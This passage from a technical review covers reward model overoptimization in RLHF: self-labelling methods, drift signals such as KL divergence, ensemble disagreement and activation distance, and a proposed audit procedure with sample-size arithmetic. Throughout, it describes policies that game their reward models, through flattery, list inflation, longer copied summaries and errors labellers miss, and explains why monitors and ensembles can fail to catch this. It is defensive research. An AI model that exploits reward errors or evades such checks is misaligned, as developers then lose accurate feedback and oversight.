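The policies improved for three or four rounds and then got slightly worse. The best policies beat ordinary PPO, winning 67% of helpfulness comparisons and losing 5%. But this comparison used the best round for each task, so extra policy training and the choice of round may explain part of the advantage. *MetaRM* doesn't separate those effects from the effect of better reward scores. The later version of the paper, *Alleviating Shifted Distribution in Human Preference Alignment through Meta-Learning* (2025),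 reports the same win rates.

### Labels from the reward model itself

Another method uses the reward model's own scores to label the policy's new responses, then trains the model on those labels. It assumes that the model already ranks most new responses correctly, whereas Shi and colleagues assumed that newer responses were better. Training can then make the model's scores more consistent, for instance by extending a high-confidence ranking to similar cases where its confidence was low.

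In *The Flip Side of RLHF*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) call their version SAVE. They add an output to the reward model that predicts the average score of the policy's responses to a prompt, and use this prediction as an anchor. The policy generates 16 responses. Those that score above the anchor count as good and those below it as bad, and an update pushes both groups' scores further from the anchor. At first, the method excludes any response within about 1.1 points of the anchor, but this margin shrinks to zero by halfway through training.

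The anchor avoids some false comparisons. In one case the policy gave two equally correct answers, "Color cinematography" and "Color motion-picture photography", which scored 7.47 and 7.72. A method that uses the highest- and lowest-scoring answers as a preference pair would have trained the reward model to prefer the second. Both scores were above the anchor of 5.38, so both answers counted as good.

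Starting from a strong open reward model with 3 billion parameters, Wang and colleagues measured average accuracy on six benchmarks.

| Training | Policy: Qwen 2.5 3B | Policy: Qwen 3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.0 | 76.0 |
| More training on old labelled pairs | 76.4 | 76.4 |
| Highest against lowest score | 76.0 | 76.1 |
| SAVE with a frozen policy | 76.4 | 76.5 |
| SAVE with a changing policy | 76.7 | 77.3 |

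SAVE's gains are small, and with a frozen policy it did about as well as more training on old labels. Letting the policy change added 0.8 points with Qwen 3, but about two-thirds of that came from a single benchmark. Public benchmarks like these also don't show whether the reward model became more accurate on the policy's own responses. The policies' win rates on Arena-Hard, a test of difficult instructions, provide some indirect evidence. Ordinary GRPO lowered the Qwen 3 policy's win rate from 31.9% to 30.2%, while a fresh policy trained against the improved reward model reached 33.9%.

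Wang and colleagues argue that policy training helps by seeking out responses that the reward model scores badly. It may well find them, but the same reward model then labels them. Suppose a fifth of the policy's responses flatter the user, and the reward model scores flattery one point too high. If the responses are otherwise equal, flattering answers score 0.8 points above the anchor and plain ones 0.2 points below it. After about 40% of training, the margin is small enough to admit both kinds of answer, and each update then pushes flattering answers up and plain ones down. The proof assumes that the training loss rises when the policy finds more of the reward model's errors, but a confident error of this kind has a low loss because the label matches it.

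*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* introduces R2M, which also feeds the reward model the policy's internal activations from processing each response. The paper finds that two responses tend to have more similar activations when people judge them alike and when the reward model gives them similar scores. R2M treats the highest- and lowest-scoring responses in each group as a preference pair, and updates only the reward model's final scoring layer and the part that reads the activations.

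After this training, accuracy on a public set of labelled comparisons rose from 72.3% to 77.4% with a Qwen policy and 78.6% with a Llama 3 policy. The Llama policy's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 34.5%, compared with 28.4% for ordinary training. The activations seem to contain useful information. Updating the scoring layer on self-made labels without them gave a win rate of 31.0%, and replacing them with random noise gave 25.4%. On summaries, self-made labels alone made the policy worse (66.9% against 75.3%), while R2M reached 81.6%.

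The activations are still the policy's representation of its own text and don't include anyone's judgment of it. R2M depends on that representation still separating good responses from bad ones as the policy changes. A policy that has trained for thousands of steps on an overrated behaviour may instead represent it as something that earns a high score. The activations and the highest-scoring response in each group would then both reinforce the reward model's mistake.

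A policy's most common answer can also serve as a label. As a baseline, Ackermann and colleagues tried an earlier method that samples ten responses, groups those with the same meaning, and prefers a response from the largest group. On Pythia 1B summaries it averaged 57.1%, below ordinary PPO's 62.9%, and varied widely between runs. Agreement among the policy's own responses may be a sign of quality for a factual question, but when training has made a bad habit common, the largest group is likely to show it.

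## Detecting when feedback no longer reaches new behaviours

Labels are expensive, so a developer needs a way to tell when the existing ones no longer cover what the policy writes. Several warning signals that need no new labels measure how unusual the policy's responses have become, or how much different reward models' scores for the same response differ. But a reward model can score an unusual response correctly and a common one badly, so these signals give false alarms and miss real errors. They are more useful for deciding what to label next than for ruling out errors.

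### KL divergence and large density ratios

To estimate the KL divergence, a developer samples responses from the current policy, computes each one's log probability under that policy and under the mixture of models that wrote the labelled responses, and averages the difference. The estimate is a reasonable guide within a single training run, because the gold reward eventually fell as the divergence grew in both Gao and colleagues' experiments and Wolf and colleagues' simulation.

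No single KL divergence works as a danger threshold, though, since the later reward models in that simulation withstood much larger divergences than the first. KL divergence also counts harmless changes. Making each of 200 tokens 5% more likely adds about 9.8 nats, while the behaviour that goes from 1 in 10,000 responses to 1 in 5 adds only 1.34.

Bai and colleagues found a roughly linear relationship between reward and the square root of the KL divergence. They hoped it would help to detect unexpected behaviour, since a sudden departure from it might be worth investigating. But these are proxy rewards, so a policy that exploits an error in the reward model can still follow the same relationship.

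The developer can avoid some of the averaging by reporting a high percentile of the density ratios across the sampled responses, such as the 95th, which is 2,000 in the running example. The case for this signal is theoretical. Huang and colleagues' bound on the reward model's error includes the average ratio, which a few enormous ratios dominate. But the bound doesn't imply that the error is large wherever the ratio is large.

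The ratio is more useful for a behaviour than for a single long response. If 200 of 1,000 current responses flatter the user, and 9 of 88,000 labelled responses did, the ratio is about 2,000, meaning flattery is about 2,000 times as common in current responses as in labelled ones. The ratio still misses a habit that was in every response from the start, such as a closing offer of further help.

### Disagreement between reward models

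*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) points out that a standard reward model outputs a single number, which gives no principled measure of uncertainty. A two-point lead for one response over another could be based on nine comparisons or nine thousand. The usual workaround is to train an ensemble of reward models that differ in their random seeds, data or pretraining, and measure how far apart their scores are.

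This measure should use the difference in score between two responses to the same prompt, because each reward model has its own arbitrary zero point. *Helping or Herding?* dealt with this by adding a small penalty during training that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

The same paper sampled five summaries per prompt every 2,000 steps of reinforcement learning and checked whether different reward models ranked them in the same order. Agreement fell as training changed the policy, and it fell most when the KL penalty was weak.

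The evidence that disagreement correlates with error is weaker. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) tested an ensemble on synthetic data with known label noise. Even in the most favourable case, its uncertainty correlated only weakly with error. On real human comparisons, using the ensemble to choose what to label next gave no significant improvement.

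Two recent tests in neighbouring fields are a little more encouraging but show similar limits. *Wrong Together* (2026) used groups of language models to simulate users. When the models estimated a contrast rather than an absolute level, an invalid estimate had an 87% chance of showing more disagreement than a valid one. The paper then considered referring the most disputed estimates to people. This reduced the share of contradicted estimates among those left, but about half of those left were unresolved at every cut-off. Disagreement helped decide which estimates people should check first, but it couldn't show that the unchecked ones were valid.

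*Nothing to Disagree About* (2026) studied models that predict how a physical scene will change. The rank correlation between the models' disagreement and their error fell from 0.56 at one step ahead to 0.22 at fifteen. When the paper pooled predictions from all the steps, the number of steps ahead ranked the errors as well as disagreement did. The same could happen in preference training, where rising disagreement may reflect little more than how long training has run.

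### Errors that every reward model shares

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show mathematically why disagreement can miss an error. In the simplest version, each reward model's error on a response is c + u, where c is an error that all the models share and u is the model's own. With J models,

variance of the average error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

expected disagreement = Var(u) × (J − 1)/J

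The shared error doesn't appear in the second formula at all. Averaging more models shrinks their individual errors and leaves the shared one untouched.

No statistic computed only from the reward models' scores can detect an error that all the models share. Suppose five reward models each give a flattering answer 2 points. The answer may be worth 2 points, or it may be worth 1 and all five models overrate it by a point. The scores are the same in both cases, so only evidence other than the scores can distinguish them.

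The earlier example with short, medium and long answers shows how this can happen. Five reward models that can use only length might learn weights between 0.85 and 0.91 points per hundred words. Each would then predict that a long answer beats a medium one by that amount, when it is really a point worse. Their predictions would differ by at most 0.06 points, but all of them would be wrong by about 1.9 points.

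Penalising disagreement wouldn't fix this. Hahami and colleagues show that several common ways of combining an ensemble's scores are limits or approximations of one formula:

cautious reward = −β log(average of exp(−r/β))

The formula gives the mean score when β is very large and the lowest score when β is close to zero. If the five weights are evenly spaced and β is 0.1, it reduces the long answer's average lead from 0.880 to 0.878.

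Members of real ensembles share many of their errors. In one audit by Afrin and Shihab, four judges were worth only about 1.5 independent ones. Their errors had an average correlation of about 0.56, and at that correlation even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1.8. The audit may underestimate the number of independent judges, because it measured errors against another learned judge, and any independent noise in that judge looks like an error shared by all four.

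It is also difficult to find a trustworthy outside measure. Afrin and Shihab compared two held-out judges from different model families and found that the rank correlation between their ratings was 0.42 on grade-school maths problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. The apparent size of an ensemble's errors therefore depends on the choice of judge.

*Helping or Herding?* gives a clear example from a trained assistant. About 8% of the responses in the preference data were lists, with roughly the same share among preferred and rejected responses. After reinforcement learning against an ensemble of five reward models, about half of the policy's responses were lists. Lists were not new to the reward models: if the two responses in a pair used them independently, about 3,200 of the 22,000 training pairs would have contrasted a list with something else. A developer who checked only behaviours with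 few labels would therefore have missed the increase in lists.

The paper's explanation draws on earlier work, which found that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between two classes but underestimate it far from the training data. Policy training can move responses into a region where all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

### Distance from the labelled data in activation space

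A further option is to measure how far a response lies from familiar ones in a language model's internal activations. Bai and colleagues used the Mahalanobis distance, which takes into account how features usually vary together. If μ is the average activation vector of the familiar texts and Σ is their covariance matrix, the score for a new vector x is

(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

If two features have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9, a response one unit above average on both scores about 1. A response one unit above average on one and one unit below on the other scores 20, although each feature is just as far from its average. The measure is therefore good at detecting new combinations of features, such as a correct answer without the usual box around it. Bai and colleagues got better results by subtracting the score that ignores correlations, which is 2 for both responses here.

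The experiment tested the method on prompts rather than responses. The method had to distinguish harmful requests from ordinary requests for help after seeing only ordinary ones. Using the best layer of the largest model, it had about an 85% chance of scoring a harmful request higher than an ordinary one. With a classifier given ten harmful examples, that chance rose to 94%. So the method can recognise an unfamiliar kind of request, but this experiment doesn't show whether it can find responses that the reward model scores wrongly.

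Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, came closer to testing that. Their reward model, InfoRM, compresses each response into a representation meant to keep only what helps predict preferences. They monitor training as follows.

1. Compute the mean and covariance of the representations of responses from the model before reinforcement learning.
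2. Measure the Mahalanobis distance of each response from the current policy.
3. Flag a response if a distance that large would have less than a 1% chance of occurring among the earlier responses, assuming that their representations follow a bell curve.
4. Report the share of responses flagged.

In experiments with four language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and fifteen datasets, the responses that GPT-4 identified as exploiting the reward were consistently outliers. The share of responses flagged stayed low early in training and then rose sharply. With an ordinary reward model, however, outliers did not reliably correspond to reward hacking, so developers can't assume the test will work on the reward model they already use.

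GPT-4 was also checking for common, known kinds of reward hacking, so the experiment is weaker evidence about new ones. The distances are measured from the policy's own earlier responses, while the preference data came from Anthropic's models. They therefore show how far the policy has moved, which may differ from how far it is from anything people have judged. Measuring from the labelled responses would make more sense for monitoring coverage.

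The compression could hide the behaviours that matter here. If no old label depended on a closing offer of help, InfoRM's objective favours discarding information about such offers. Responses with and without one would then have similar representations, however common the offer became. Distance between representations also can't distinguish a new way of exploiting the reward model from a new and better way of answering, and it wouldn't reveal a familiar fault that labellers have always overlooked.

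### Testing the old reward model on new labels

New labels allow a much more direct test. Before refitting the reward model, the developer has people compare responses from the current policy and checks how often the existing reward model agrees with their choices. Meta's batch matrix shows how informative this test can be.

The old reward model should be tested on the new comparisons before they enter the training data, because afterwards they can no longer show how it would have done on them. Some comparisons should also stay out of the refit so that they can be used to test the new reward model. The people who label the new comparisons should label some of the old generator's responses in the same week, as a control for changes in labelling standards.

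The reward model's predicted probabilities are worth checking along with its choices. Suppose it predicts that people will prefer the new policy to the old one 70% of the time, but people choose the new policy in 100 of 200 comparisons. The standard error is about 3.5 percentage points, so the 20-point gap is far too large to be chance. The reward model could overrate the new policy this much while its accuracy on ordinary pairs hardly changed. The test is fair only if the reward model scores the same conversations that people judge.

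Bai and colleagues found that a reward model trained on helpfulness alone was very well calibrated on held-out comparisons, meaning that responses won about as often as it predicted. But they trusted this calibration only within the range of scores they had studied. They found that it got worse at higher scores, and training moves the policy toward those scores.

Their second preference model, trained on a separate half of the data, is an easier check because it needs no labels on new responses. It detects errors caused by the particular comparisons in the first model's training data. In the running example, though, each half of the data would contain only four or five of the nine useful comparisons, so both models could easily overrate the behaviour.

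*Helping or Herding?* shows how much the choice of second model matters. It evaluated policies with both a larger reward model trained on the same kind of preference data and PaLM 2, a general language model not trained on those preferences. Evaluating with PaLM 2 revealed more cases where further training made the policy worse. Nie and colleagues also use two models to evaluate each new version of Meta's chatbot, one that scores responses separately and one that evaluates them in pairs. But both start from the same Llama model and are trained on the same preference datasets, so they are likely to share gaps in coverage.

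It also helps to have someone read what the policy writes. *Helping or Herding?* found its examples of reward hacking this way. Besides the lists, summaries had doubled in length and copied more from their sources, and summaries from policies trained for factual accuracy had begun to leave out numbers. None of the reward models penalised these changes, but simple scripts could count them once a person had noticed them.

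### Why fixed benchmarks are weak substitutes

A public benchmark takes much less work than any of this, but it tests the reward model on responses collected earlier, usually from other models, so it won't cover a behaviour that appeared last week.

Even a benchmark that includes the right behaviours can be misleading. Ranking accuracy counts every misranking equally, but Shang and colleagues showed in April 2026 that the harm a mistake does depends on the policy. For example, a reward model might give a terrible response 0.4 points when it deserves −1. If the policy's responses average 0, training makes the terrible response more common because it scores above average. If they average 0.6, training makes it less common, even though the reward model's benchmark score is the same.

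This also means that a mistake can become harmful again. Late in one round, the policy's average reward may have risen enough that the mistake no longer matters. If the next round restarts from the original fine-tuned model, the average drops and the terrible response again scores above it.

Malik and colleagues similarly found that a high score on RewardBench 2 didn't prevent failure when the reward model and the policy had different base models. The best reward model on a leaderboard may therefore not be the best one for a developer's own policy. A short training run with that policy, followed by a few hundred human comparisons, is a better way to choose a reward model. Adjusting benchmark scores for the policy, as Shang and colleagues tried, helps only a little.

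Benchmarks are still worth running after each refit, because a sudden ten-point drop probably means something has broken. But a steady score is not evidence that the reward model still works on the current policy.

### A monitoring procedure

The procedure below combines parts from published work. The combination and the thresholds are suggestions, and no experiment has tested them as a whole.

**1. Sampling the current policy.** At regular points in training, the developer should generate 3,000 responses to prompts that represent real use. Nie and colleagues remove near-duplicate prompts from their user data before sending it to annotators, then adjust the mix to match real traffic or chosen targets. That makes sense for choosing what to label, but removing duplicates changes how common each behaviour looks, so the developer should measure frequencies before removing them.

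**The second step is to group the responses by behaviour.** Nie and colleagues find clusters in user traffic using embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Applied directly to responses, this method would tend to group them by topic, such as recipes or legal advice. Subtracting the average embedding of several responses to the same prompt should remove much of the topic. A person or a language model can then describe what the responses in each cluster have in common. These descriptions work better as tags than as exclusive categories, since one response can both flatter the user and use a list.

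**3. Counting labelled contrasts.** The next step is to count, for each tag, the old comparisons in which exactly one of the two responses has it. Someone should also read a sample of the tagged responses, because tagging errors can make a rare behaviour look well covered. If a tagger wrongly marks 1% of 88,000 labelled responses as flattering, it adds about 880 false examples to the nine real ones.

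The count should include only comparisons that the reward model trained on. Nie and colleagues filter their comparisons by criteria such as differences in length and emoji count, to keep the reward model from relying on superficial features. This kind of filter can also remove the evidence about whether people want more emojis.

**4. Choosing what to audit.** The table applies these steps to invented figures for a policy whose reward model learned from 44,000 comparisons. The counts assume that the two responses in each comparison were independent.

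| Behaviour | Labelled responses | Current responses | Labelled contrasts | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flatters the user | 0.01% | 20% | 9 | Audit first |
| Uses a list | 8% | 50% | 6,500 | Audit, because it has grown so much |
| Ends with an offer of help | 100% | 100% | 0 | Audit with edited responses |
| Admits uncertainty | 10% | 0.1% | 7,900 | Check the score against old labels |
| Begins with a greeting | 30% | 32% | 18,500 | Leave |

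Behaviours that are becoming more common and have fewer than about 100 labelled contrasts are the highest priority. The behaviour that has almost disappeared also deserves attention, because the reward model may be underrating it and the current policy's outputs will provide little evidence either way. There are plenty of old comparisons for this behaviour, so checking it requires no new labels.

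**5. Running the audit.** For each chosen behaviour, the auditors collect 100 pairs of current responses, with only one response in each pair showing it. The usual labellers judge the pairs, and a better-informed expert judges a sample. If every response shows the behaviour, or it always comes with some other change, the auditors remove it from one copy of a response and have people compare the two versions.

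The next step is to compare the labels with the reward model's predictions. Suppose the reward model scores flattering answers 0.78 points higher than the alternatives, which predicts that people will choose them 69% of the time. If labellers choose them in 30 of the 100 pairs, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 21% to 39%, so the reward model is clearly wrong.

**6. Decide what to do.**

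| Audit result | Likely problem | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model, labellers and expert agree | None for this behaviour | Continue training |
| Reward model rates the behaviour higher than labellers and expert do | Too few relevant labels, or a reward model that can't fit them | Pause, add comparisons and refit |
| Reward model rates it lower than labellers and expert do | The policy may be losing a good behaviour | Sample it from older or other models, label it and refit |
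| Reward model and labellers agree, but the expert disagrees | Wrong labels | Change how people judge before buying more |

Whether to pause training immediately depends on how quickly the behaviour is spreading. If its odds double every 100 training steps, it will go from 0.5% of responses to 20% in about 560 steps. If new labels will arrive before then, training can continue. Otherwise it should stop, and after the refit it should resume from a checkpoint saved before the behaviour began to spread.

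The developer then tests the new reward model on audit pairs that weren't in its training data, and returns to the first step. Monitoring is still needed after a successful repair, because Wolf and colleagues found some overoptimization after four rounds with every method they tried.

### How many samples the checks need

A sample without a single example of some behaviour puts a limit on how common it can be. If the behaviour's true rate is p, the chance of missing it in n independent responses is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives

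p ≈ 3/n

If a reader finds no invented citations in 300 responses, the developer can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of responses contain one. With 3,000 responses, the limit is 0.1%. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 responses. Ten responses to the same prompt don't count as ten independent ones, because the policy may make the same mistake in all of them.

To detect a fall in accuracy, the developer compares two groups of labelled pairs, for example one from the old generator and one from the current policy. For accuracies a and b, the usual test at the 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting the difference if each group has about

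n = 7.85 × [a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)] / (a − b)²

comparisons. A fall from 75% to 65% takes about 330 comparisons per group. A fall from 75% to 72% takes about 3,400.

Overall accuracy is therefore an inefficient way to find a problem with one behaviour. Suppose 5% of current responses show the behaviour, so that 9.5% of random pairs contain one response that shows it and one that doesn't. If the reward model's accuracy on those pairs drops from 75% to 30%, its overall accuracy falls by only 4.3 points. Detecting that fall takes about 1,700 comparisons per group, whereas an audit of 100 pairs chosen for this contrast would make the problem obvious.

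The audit can be small because it is meant to detect a large error. If people reject a behaviour 70% of the time, about 47 comparisons give an 80% chance of detecting that their preference isn't evenly split. If the rejection rate is 60%, the same chance requires about 194. The procedure uses 100 comparisons as a compromise, which measures the preference to within about 10 percentage points.

Finding those pairs can take much more sampling than labelling. When a behaviour appears in 1% of responses, the developer needs to generate about 5,000 random pairs to find 100 in which only one response shows it. Software can generate the pairs and do most of the sorting, so people only have to judge the 100. Pairs selected this way don't measure the reward model's overall accuracy, because they overrepresent the behaviour.

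Frequent checks produce false alarms. At the usual 5% level, twenty independent checks have a 64% chance of at least one false alarm, and tracking 100 behaviours produces about five false alarms at every check. Dividing the 5% by 100 corrects for this, but the developer then needs a difference of about 3.5 standard errors before acting. With 3,000 responses at each check, a rise from 1% to 2% is only 3.2 standard errors, so it would be sensible to wait and see whether the rise appears again at the next check.

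### When labellers cannot judge the behaviour

These calculations assume that people recognise the behaviour. If a reader notices only one in five invented citations, finding none in 300 responses rules out only rates above 5%, rather than above 1%. If the reader never notices them, finding none doesn't rule out any rate.

If labellers can't see a fault, their choices in an audit will look the same as if they didn't mind it. A reward model trained on their earlier labels will match those choices, so the audit won't reveal the problem.

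In an example from Bai and colleagues, their assistant explained the origin of the word "gaol" with subtle mistakes that most readers would probably need a reference book to find. The researchers warn that once errors become this subtle, human feedback no longer penalises them properly.

A developer can measure the problem by inserting a known error into copies of 100 sound responses and having labellers compare each copy with its original, without telling them what to look for. If they choose the original about half the time, their ordinary labels contain almost no information about errors of that kind, and collecting more such labels won't help.

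Labellers may do better with a reference book, a way to run the code, or a specialist to consult. Once they have this help, the developer should repeat the planted-fault test, then relabel the old comparisons as well as the new ones, because the old labels contain the same mistakes. If nobody can judge the behaviour even with help, preference data can't correct the reward model's score for it. But if software can recognise the behaviour, the developer can still count how often it occurs and prevent training from making it more common.
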